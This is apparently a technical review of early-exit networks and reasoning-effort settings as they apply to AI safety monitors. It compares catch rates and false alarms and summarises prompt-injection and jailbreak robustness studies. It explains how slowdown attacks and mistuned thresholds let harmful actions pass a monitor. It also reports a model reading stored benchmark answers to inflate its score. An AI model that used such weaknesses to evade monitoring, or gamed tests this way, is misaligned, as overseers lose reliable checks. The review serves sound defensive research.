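Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The network stops at the first exit where the entropy is below that exit's threshold, or at the last exit if it hasn't stopped earlier. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) describes another very common rule, which is to stop when the highest class probability passes a threshold. When there are only two possible verdicts, the network does more computation on uncertain inputs under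 both rules.

BranchyNet trains all the exits jointly by minimising a weighted sum of their errors. In one test, weighting the first exit at 1.0 and the last at 0.3 gave 1% higher accuracy than equal weights. Developers can instead train the main network first, freeze it and then add the exits. In *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*, Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane (2021) explain that joint training can be more accurate but lets the exits interfere with one another, while freezing leaves the main network's final answer unchanged. The frozen design resembles running probes on a monitored model in stages.

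The savings in BranchyNet depended on the task:

| Network and images | Accuracy without exits | Accuracy with exits | Left at first exit | Speed-up (CPU / GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.20% | 99.25% | 94.3% | 5.4 / 4.7 times |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 78.38% | 79.19% | 65.6% | 1.5 / 2.4 times |
| ResNet-110, small photographs | 80.70% | 79.17% | 41.5% | 1.9 / 1.9 times |

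Two of the networks became slightly more accurate. Joint training probably helped. Stopping early may also have helped by preventing what Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues call over-thinking in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (2020), where deeper layers change a correct early prediction to a wrong one. The reported speed-ups are somewhat inflated, because Teerapittayanon and colleagues picked the thresholds from the same accuracy and runtime curves that they report, and they processed one image at a time. A busy monitor would gain less if it processed inputs in larger batches, because the hardware has to wait for the slowest input in each batch.

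Bolukbasi and colleagues compared early exits with choosing among three separate image classifiers: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. Choosing among the networks was 2.8 times as fast as using ResNet50 alone, with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy, and 1.9 times as fast with no loss. Early exits inside ResNet50 sped it up by only 8% with a one-point loss and 22% with a five-point loss. A policy that ignored the input gave speed-ups of 1% and 10% at the same losses, so adapting to the input helped a little.

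The researchers attribute the difference to how accuracy grows with computing time. Accuracy rises fairly steadily within one network, but between a small network and a large one, the last few percentage points take far more time. For 82% of the images, the larger networks couldn't have improved on AlexNet, because either all three networks were right or all three were wrong. This supports building monitors as a cascade of separate models, at least where the small model needs very little computing time.

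### Early exit in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, and some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, varied how many of a text generator's eight layers ran for each token. With a perfect exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's, the generator used only 1.5 layers per token on average, and its news summaries were almost as good as with all eight.

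The best practical rule for stopping early measured the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. In one setting, it used 1.7 layers per token for summaries and ran 3.5 times as fast. But it doubled the total arithmetic in the generator, because each confidence check had to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The speedup came from running these checks in parallel with the next layer. A monitor that chooses between two verdicts would largely avoid this overhead.

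Schuster and colleagues also tried a difficulty signal that took less compute. The network stopped processing a token when a layer hardly changed the network's internal state. This often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token, so unequal effort can give worse results than equal effort when the difficulty signal is poor.

Spending more computation on suspicious inputs is similar to spending more on promising passages in question answering. *Don't Read Too Much Into It* (Wu, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) tested the latter by giving a 24-layer model a question and 30 passages, of which perhaps only one held the answer. It measured how many layers per passage each method needed to keep 95% of the full model's accuracy. Running every passage to the same depth took 9.5 layers. Judging each passage separately and stopping when it seemed not to hold the answer took 9.0. A scheduler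 that compared the passages and gave the next layer to the most promising one took 5.6.

Nearly all the saving came from comparing inputs with one another. A monitor could do this when reviewing a finished session, because it can rank all the steps before looking closely at any. This is harder when each action has to wait for approval, since the later actions don't exist yet.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that successive generations of language models have become less suited to early exit because their layers are less redundant. Larger models are still better suited to it than smaller ones. Models that activate only some of their parts for each token are less suited to it than those that use every part, and further training after the main run tends to make models less suited to it. An operator who adds early exits to a current model shouldn't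 expect the speed-ups reported in 2017 or 2022.

Looped language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can vary the number of passes, now use this idea too. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces Ouro, a family of such models with a learned exit gate, and relates its training objective to PonderNet's. The gate otherwise tends towards always using the maximum number of passes, so the objective rewards it for spreading its exits across passes. *CHASE* (2026) puts a similar gate in another type of looped model. It assigns any leftover probability to the last pass, much like Graves's remainder, and chooses when to exit using a threshold on the cumulative exit probability.

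*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) compares varied and fixed effort at equal average compute, which Graves's parity test did not do. On school mathematics problems, looped models that varied the number of passes per token were more accurate at every average depth than models that used a fixed number. This is good evidence for varying effort, although on a task where every problem has a definite answer. The paper also addresses the batching problem with a scheduler that requires each token's exit to be predicted one pass ahead. A gate trained to make this prediction was about as accurate as the original.

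Results for early-exit methods are hard to compare because researchers test them on different data and networks, with no standard protocol. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 163 papers on computer vision, therefore did not rank the methods numerically.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

Almost all these results are averages, but an operator also has to plan for the worst case. For example, a hypothetical monitor's full network uses 100 units of computation per input, with early exits after 20 and 50 units. Each exit classifier adds 2 units for every input that reaches it.

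| Exit | Cost of finishing there | Share of ordinary traffic | Share of harder traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 70% | 20% |
| Second | 54 | 20% | 30% |
| Last | 104 | 10% | 50% |
| **Average cost** | | **36.6** | **72.6** |

On ordinary traffic, the network uses an average of $0.7 \times 22 + 0.2 \times 54 + 0.1 \times 104 = 36.6$ units of compute per input, 63% less than it would use without exits. The worst case is 104 units, 2.8 times the average and slightly more than the network would use without exits. An exit that few inputs use adds more compute than it saves. The first exit reduces average compute only if more than about 6% of inputs leave there, assuming those inputs would otherwise leave at the second exit.

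If the operator buys just enough hardware to check 1,000 ordinary inputs per second, that hardware can check only about 500 per second on the harder traffic, and about 350 if every input runs to the last exit. The rest must wait or go through unchecked. A change in what users ask for could cause this shortfall, and so could a slowdown attack, in which someone makes inputs that force the maximum effort. An equal-effort monitor uses more compute on ordinary traffic, but its capacity doesn't fall when inputs get harder.

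### Calibrating the exits

An exit rule based on confidence works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Intermediate classifiers often aren't well calibrated. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) notes that overconfident classifiers cause the network to exit too soon, which reduces accuracy unless developers tune the confidence thresholds. Developers do this on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training.

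Schuster and colleagues turned the tuning into a statistical guarantee. They start with a strict threshold, test it on held-out prompts, and loosen it in small steps until a test fails. They then keep the last threshold that passed. With 95% probability, the resulting model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\right] \le \delta,$$

where $D$ measures how far the early-exit output differs from the full model's output and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also measures agreement with the full model, so it does nothing about the full model's own mistakes.

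Even when the inputs don't change, later exits can be tuned badly. *CalexNet* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2025) points out that developers usually set a later exit's threshold using the whole held-out set, although only the harder inputs reach that exit, as in Viola and Jones's face detector. Suppose a later exit is right on 99% of 800 easy inputs and 70% of 200 hard ones. Its accuracy on the whole set is 93%, but if the first exit releases all the easy inputs, its accuracy in use is 70%. *CalexNet* proposes setting each threshold using only the inputs that would reach that exit, but these run out quickly. The paper grouped 100 image classes into 20 partly because fewer than 30 examples per class would have remained after the first exit, too few for a stable threshold.

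Inputs that differ from the tuning data are a bigger problem. *CAPEEN* (2024), on image captioning, starts from the observation that a threshold tuned on clean images may fail on distorted ones. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) added noise to test images and found that methods with fixed thresholds, including one designed to control risk, produced much worse captions. Adjusting the thresholds as new images arrived worked better.

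A monitor could adjust its thresholds in the same way, but relying on this would be risky. *CAPEEN* adjusts thresholds using a reward based on the gain in the network's confidence minus a penalty for computation. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so confident mistakes would go unnoticed. The thresholds would also depend on incoming traffic, some of which may come from attackers.

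*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) provides direct evidence that thresholds for monitors don't transfer well. It tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and the best threshold was 0.01 on two of the datasets and 0.73 on another. An exit threshold tuned on one kind of attack could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

### Rare harm and average accuracy

The compute savings in these experiments should carry over to monitors better than the accuracy results. When harm is rare, a monitor uses nearly all its compute on harmless inputs, which networks that stop early can often process with little compute. But average accuracy is a poor guide to the share of harmful inputs a monitor catches.

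Suppose the three-exit monitor checks a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its first exit releases 700,000 of the million. If that exit is right 99.99% of the time, it makes 70 mistakes, and all 70 could be harmful actions that it passed. The monitor would then miss at least 70% of the harmful actions, even though the exit's accuracy would be excellent by the standards of any of these papers.

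The guarantee from Schuster and colleagues has the same gap. If the full monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and the early-exit version catches none, the two disagree on 90 actions in a million, or 0.009%. A tolerance of 2% would allow more than 200 times as many disagreements.

An operator could respond by setting a much stricter threshold for stopping early with a "harmless" verdict than with a "harmful" one. Aperstein and Apartsin already use a separate threshold for each class. But to be 95% confident that an exit wrongly releases fewer than 1% of harmful inputs, the operator would need to test it on about 300 independent harmful inputs that resemble future attacks and find no misses.

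## Experiments on longer reasoning in language models

A language model that reasons in text can vary its computation without early exits by writing more or less before it answers. Researchers have tested whether the extra text is worth the extra computation, mainly on mathematics, science questions and programming, where they can check every answer.

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues argued that using more compute while a model answers can improve reasoning more than making the model larger, if the compute is allocated well. That requires a way to tell which problems should get more of it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates three ways of using the extra compute: lengthening one chain of reasoning, sampling several finished answers and combining them, and searching over partial solutions. These methods fail in different ways, so results for one may not apply to another.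 Effort settings mainly control the length of a single chain.

### How developers set reasoning effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways developers build effort levels such as low, medium and high, which look alike across models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Qwen3 has a token budget, and the software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out. During training, the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that went over a budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty for every token.

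Researchers who study open models can also force the length of the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) explains a common method called budget forcing. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the budget, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. If the model tries to finish sooner, the software inserts "Wait" to keep it reasoning. Asking the model for a certain length is less precise. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length of the reasoning.

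None of these methods guarantees that a higher level will do better on a particular input. The "medium" levels of two models are also barely comparable, so an operator who replaces the model inside a monitor would have to remeasure the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate at every level.

### Training a model to choose

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. The training data didn't include labels for how hard each problem was. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 points after NoThink, up to 1.2 after Short and 1.0 after Long. The NoThink and Short rewards shrank with every token, so NoThink earned the most for answers up to about 800 tokens, and Short for longer answers up to about 3,000. An answer that ran past its mode's limit counted as wrong.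 The researchers also had to keep the model from settling on one mode, because a mode that earns slightly more gets used more, and training then reinforces it further.

On 500 held-out competition problems, the model used 41% fewer tokens on average (2,811 instead of 4,796), while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model never saw the problems' difficulty ratings, which run from 1 to 5, but it used NoThink for most of the easiest problems and Long for most of the hardest. Versions trained to always use the same mode would have needed 27% more tokens to match this model's accuracy. This advantage disappeared on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, where the model chose Long almost every time.

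An earlier attempt failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The model could choose between two modes but soon used only one. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and longer reasoning didn't solve the puzzles the model got wrong. Some puzzles were harder than others, but hardly any were hard in a way that more tokens could fix, so the model had nothing to learn from. This matters for monitors because longer reasoning wouldn't make the request to "clean up old branches" easier to judge either.

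Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, started from the same small model but gave it an explicit difficulty signal, the share of attempts on which a reference model had solved the problem. A correct answer earned a bonus, which the training multiplied by

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha T}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens the model used, $\tau$ is the reference model's average on that problem, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. A correct answer without thinking earns the full bonus. If the model reasons for as long as the reference model usually does, a correct answer earns 41% of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves and 91% on one that it solves a tenth of the time, so long reasoning reduces the bonus only slightly on hard problems.

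The model trained with When2Think thought before answering on about 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. On AIME 2024, the share of problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, with 28% fewer tokens. The model chose to think on every AIME problem, so choosing whether to think doesn't explain the gain. A version trained to think every time scored 57.3% with slightly fewer tokens. DeepScaleR-Preview, a model trained on the same problems without When2Think's difficulty rule, scored 58.0% with 17% fewer tokens than When2Think.

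Choosing when to think saved compute on easier problems. On a set of altered grade-school problems, When2Think used 36% fewer tokens than the version that always thought, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

Another weakness of the difficulty signal is that a low success rate can mean either that a problem needs longer reasoning or that the model can't solve it at all. The reward also doesn't penalise length when the answer is wrong, so the model isn't trained to give up early on problems it can't solve. Jitkrittum and colleagues found a similar fault in their confidence rule, which used its budget to escalate randomly labelled images.

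### What each effort level adds for an agent

Sun and colleagues trained nothing. They varied the effort setting of eight existing models, most of them from mid-2026, and kept the tasks and prompts fixed. They used two sets of questions, AIME 2026 and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench for command-line work and SWE-Bench Pro for repairing software. Some of their results, as percentages of correct answers or solved tasks, were:

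| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
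| Claude Sonnet 5, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

In mathematics, most of the gain comes from the first step up from no reasoning. GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, gains more from the later steps than GPT-5.6-sol does. The results on agent tasks are less regular. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra high reasoning on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before.

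Some of those losses are luck, because each agent task ran only once per effort level. Sun and colleagues also analysed another programming test with four runs per task, and found losses there too, but at rates comparable to chance. The losses are therefore weak evidence that higher effort harms particular tasks. An operator who runs a task once at a higher level may still fail where a lower level would have succeeded.

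The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro removes a flaw that exaggerated the benefit of high effort. In the original, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at extra high. But the software's stored history could contain the official repair, and the model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Once the researchers removed the history, the model solved 59.1% at both levels. The margin of error is wide because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent gain probably came from looking up answers. A greater tendency to look things up could be useful in a monitor that can open files and check addresses.

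Higher effort also cost more on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where it couldn't improve the result. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, extra high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low. A model on a fixed setting may think less about easier inputs, but it doesn't cut back as far as a lower setting would. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much in total.

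Sun and colleagues then asked seven of the models to read each task description and pick the lowest level that would suffice. The models' choices were not consistently better than random assignment. The models in the two training experiments chose much more sensibly, but they had practised on thousands of problems with known answers. The difficulty of an agent task may also become clear only after the work has started.

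A simpler policy worked better. The agent started at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if an outside check found that the first attempt had failed. On every test, this policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort, and it saved a median of 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. For Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost fell by 30.5%.

Part of the benefit comes from having a second attempt. On the programming test with repeated runs, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks under this policy and 79.9% with two attempts at the extra high setting, which cost 59% more. A monitor can't copy the policy directly, because it has no outside check to show when its first verdict is wrong. It has to use its own score to decide when to escalate, and it may be confident but wrong.

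### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. When the researchers raised the effort level of OpenAI's o3, its accuracy stayed about the same on the mathematical version and improved on the code version.

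DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the mathematical version with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but only when the researchers didn't request a particular length. In that setup, they sampled five answers per question and compared the longer ones with the shorter ones, so a long answer may be a symptom of confusion instead of its cause.

On another task, models predicted students' grades from data that included misleading features. When they reasoned longer, they shifted from sensible features to plausible but wrong ones, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length, so the decline seems to occur only with certain kinds of input.

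Monitors read agent sessions full of code and numbers that have nothing to do with whether an action is harmful. Gema and colleagues observed that models reasoning at length tried to use everything in the prompt. A monitor that did this could mistake innocent details for evidence of harm. The result with worked examples suggests that adding a few labelled cases to the monitor's policy would be an easy remedy.

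Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied how models abandon correct answers. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and forced it to answer, and they defined a problem's difficulty as the least reasoning the model needed to answer correctly. On questions about images and diagrams, models often wrote long chains of reasoning even when they could answer correctly with none, so the length of a chain was a poor guide to difficulty. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended ones, a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Methods that end reasoning early removed up to half of the redundant text but didn't reduce how often models abandoned correct answers.

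Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average, but that requires knowing the correct answer. The figure would be even less informative for a monitor with two verdicts, because any chain of reasoning that changed its verdict even once, even at random, would count as having been right at some point.

Two other papers describe the same overall curve. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that gains shrink as the reasoning budget grows, and that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with length and then falls, as the output becomes unstable and repetitive.

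No one seems to have published a rerun of the apple-and-orange tasks on models from 2026, so it's unclear whether irrelevant details still mislead them. On ordinary hard problems, newer models mostly keep improving as they reason longer. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, nearly every model's scores on AIME and GPQA were highest, or tied for highest, at its highest effort level. Kimi K3's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at max, but these were single runs and the margins of error overlap.

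Models can need a lot of reasoning to handle long inputs. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested whether models could find a particular sequence in a long text. Every model did much worse with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4 kept improving as its reasoning budget grew. A monitor does a similar task when it looks for related steps scattered across a long session.

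*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that, as compute increased, accuracy across 19 open models levelled off early on easy tests and much later on hard ones. On most easy inputs, high effort is therefore more likely to waste compute than to worsen the verdict.

### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to mislead?

A monitor also has to withstand people trying to make it reach the wrong verdict. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different amounts of reasoning, with no special training against the attacks. Some tests asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring an attacker-controlled passage, and others asked it to answer a question using a web page containing planted instructions. The attacks'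 success rate fell towards zero in most of these settings as reasoning increased.

In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, longer reasoning did not lower the attack success rate when attackers sought harmful information and could rephrase the request. The attacker soon found wordings that no longer clearly broke the rules, and even human graders disagreed about whether the answers were harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity in the rules, which longer reasoning does little to resolve.

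Forty people also tried by hand to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning therefore helped against human attackers but did not come close to stopping them.

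At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have been stuck in an unproductive loop, or harder attacks may have caused both the longer reasoning and the failures. Either way, an operator shouldn't take a long chain of reasoning as evidence that the monitor has examined an input well.

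Wu and colleagues repeated the main test on 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With larger budgets, QwQ-32B ignored more of the planted instructions, up from about 35% to 75%. It also got better at keeping a secret contained in its instructions, up from about 60% to 80%. The researchers think the gain came mainly from the prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, in line with the earlier result.

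The result reversed when the researchers assumed that an attacker could see the reasoning. They counted a failure if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. By that measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. This way of counting explains much of the drop, because every extra token adds another chance of a failure, just as every extra step in a session adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token carried an independent risk of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The result measures leaks from the reasoning, so it doesn't mean that longer reasoning produced worse answers.

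How much this matters for a monitor depends on who sees its reasoning. Most operators can keep it private, but Claude Code's monitor returns the reason for a block to the agent, which could reveal something about how the monitor decides. Wu and colleagues also warn that hidden reasoning is risky if the model can use tools while it thinks, because a planted instruction could trigger an action before the final answer. This risk applies only to monitors that run commands to investigate.

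McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, argue that extra compute protects a model only if it already copes reasonably well with attacked inputs, because a model can't follow a defensive instruction about an input it has badly misread. They tested three image-reading models with different amounts of training on attacked images, and increased compute by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt. Against strong attacks, five repetitions raised the average number of steps an attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no such training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the one with light training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with heavy training.

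Repeating an instruction is a crude stand-in for reasoning, so the researchers also let the models reason in text about 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without the training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains passed the paper's strict significance test, but the first would have passed a looser one, and the differences between the gains are small for 200 images. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the training helps models benefit from reasoning. In it, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from thinking longer about attacked images until the researchers had trained its image-reading part to withstand such attacks.

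If the same holds for text, a developer should train a monitor on attacked inputs before making it reason longer about them. This is plausible, but the experiments used image attacks, mostly against smaller models, and text attacks can work quite differently.

### Monitoring without an answer key

These tasks resemble some monitoring decisions much more closely than others. Rebuilding the disguised login token takes several steps and has a definite result, so longer reasoning should help as it does in mathematics. Spotting that a web page contains instructions the agent shouldn't follow resembles the clear-cut tests of Zaremba and colleagues. Many moderation decisions take only one step, such as recognising a threat, or depend on exactly what a policy prohibits. The results on Countdown and ambiguous misuse requests suggest that extra tokens won't help much with those decisions.

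Accuracy on a mathematics test also can't be converted into a catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Comparisons of guard models with reasoning on and off measure that catch rate directly.

The lack of an answer key also affects training. Kassenaar and colleagues could reward the right amount of reasoning because a program marked every answer. When a deployed monitor wrongly blocks an action, the user may complain or approve the action anyway, so the operator learns of the mistake. When it wrongly passes a harmful action, often nobody notices. A monitor that learned how long to think from this feedback would be rewarded for thinking longer before raising an alarm, but rarely for thinking longer before letting something through. Random audits could supply some of the missing cases, but if one action in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would have to audit about a million actions to find 100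 harmful ones.

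## Controlled comparisons of monitors with and without reasoning

To test directly whether reasoning helps a monitor, researchers can run it on the same inputs with and without reasoning and compare the catch rates at the same false-alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues did this for 19 combinations of model and task. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them but lowered the average catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19.

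### Accuracy and catch rate

The experiment covered safety classification, the usual task of a guard model, and hallucination detection. In hallucination detection, a model reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the source supports the answer.

Five of the models were ordinary language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked them either to write out their reasoning before giving the label or to give the label immediately. QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason by default, so to turn reasoning off, the researchers started the response with an empty reasoning block. They also tested models trained for each task. One was the 8-billion-parameter guard model described earlier, a Llama they had fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning. The others were two sizes of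 Lynx, a published hallucination detector.

The researchers used label probabilities as scores. To read them, they filled in the verdict up to the point where the label belongs. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had finished reasoning.

Some of the averages, as percentages without and then with reasoning, were:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
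|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 | 62.6 / 46.0 |
| Llama 8B, not fine-tuned, safety | 80.0 / 77.7 | 31.8 / 29.5 | 57.4 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 80.5 / 81.8 | 36.1 / 24.1 | 62.5 / 57.8 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 / 80.6 | 31.7 / 8.1 | 59.1 / 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety | 81.9 / 80.2 | 39.9 / 22.3 | 63.4 / 54.9 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 | 59.0 / 60.5 |
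| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 | 65.6 / 69.1 |

If the fine-tuned safety classifier kept these rates in the earlier example of a million actions, it would catch 40 of the 100 harmful actions without reasoning and about 14 with it, with 9,999 false alarms in both cases. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it.

Some of the accuracy gain has little to do with better judgement. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, the smallest Llama was right 44.7% of the time without reasoning and 75.2% with it. But it scored a random harmful message above a random harmless one 91% of the time without reasoning, and only 83% with it. Its accuracy without reasoning was low because it flagged far too many messages, and an operator could fix most of that by raising the threshold, which uses no extra compute.

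By this ranking measure, reasoning helped in only two of the nine safety comparisons but in seven of the ten on hallucination, probably because some hallucination cases need several steps of work. FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, has cases like the disguised login token, which take a lot of computation to judge correctly. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on FinanceBench from 60.2% to 89.5%. Its catch rate rose only from 10.2% to 15.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but from 19.0% to 53.4% at 5% and from 29.6% to 92.0% at 15%. Most of the improvement therefore came at false-alarm rates that few operators could accept.

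The clearest exception at a 1% false-alarm rate is CovidQA, a set of medical questions. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, and the other two reasoning models also improved by more than 35 points. At the default threshold, QwQ-32B with reasoning had a false-alarm rate of 2.4% on this set, so the researchers barely had to tighten the threshold to reach 1%.

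### Why errors look certain

Chegini and colleagues attribute the lower catch rates to polarisation, in which reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The fine-tuned safety classifier gave most inputs a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it reasoned, whether its verdict was right or wrong. Without reasoning, it scored many inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to fall in that range.

The catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order in which the scores rank the inputs, so pushing scores towards the extremes has no effect if the order stays the same. This polarisation lowers the catch rate when harmless inputs end up mixed in with harmful ones at the very top.

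Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. At its default threshold, a monitor without reasoning catches 800 harmful inputs and wrongly flags 150 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false alarms to ten, a rate of 1%. If 400 harmful inputs score above 0.8, the monitor catches 40% of harmful inputs at that false-alarm rate.

With reasoning, the monitor still catches 800 harmful inputs but wrongly flags only 50 others, so its accuracy rises from 82.5% to 87.5%. However, all 850 flagged inputs now score close to 1, and ranking them by score doesn't help separate the harmful inputs from the false alarms. Raising the threshold enough to remove 40 of the 50 false alarms also removes about four-fifths of the harmful inputs it had caught, which lowers the catch rate to 16%.

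Something similar seems to have happened with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless inputs. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, so the total fell to 453. But its average accuracy on safety fell slightly, which suggests that reasoning also made it miss many harmful inputs it had flagged without reasoning.

The researchers also tracked the probability of a positive verdict during reasoning, averaged over inputs that ended as false alarms. It rose steadily towards certainty, partly because they had selected inputs whose final score was wrongly high. The spread of scores across all inputs is better evidence of polarisation.

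Training a model to reason may make the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model's catch rate at 1% was 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Fine-tuning raised the rate without reasoning to 40.0% but lowered the rate with reasoning to 13.8%, so the gap grew from about 2 points to 26. Among the models with 32 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the catch rate by 12 points for Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, by 18 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 24 for QwQ.

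### Remedies

Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from monitoring with and without reasoning. For hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, the average generally did about as well as the better mode or beat it. On CovidQA, it caught 79.2% of hallucinations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 70.6% for reasoning alone.

Averaging helped much less on safety. For the five ordinary models, the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate was between 3.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher than without reasoning. Accuracy was usually close to that of the better mode. Averaging requires running the monitor in both modes on every input, and if false alarms have to be rare, running it only without reasoning works about as well.

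Telling models to answer "unsafe" only when they were at least 90% certain worked better for those that reasoned. On ToxicChat, it raised QwQ-32B's catch rate at 1% from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The same models still did better overall without reasoning.

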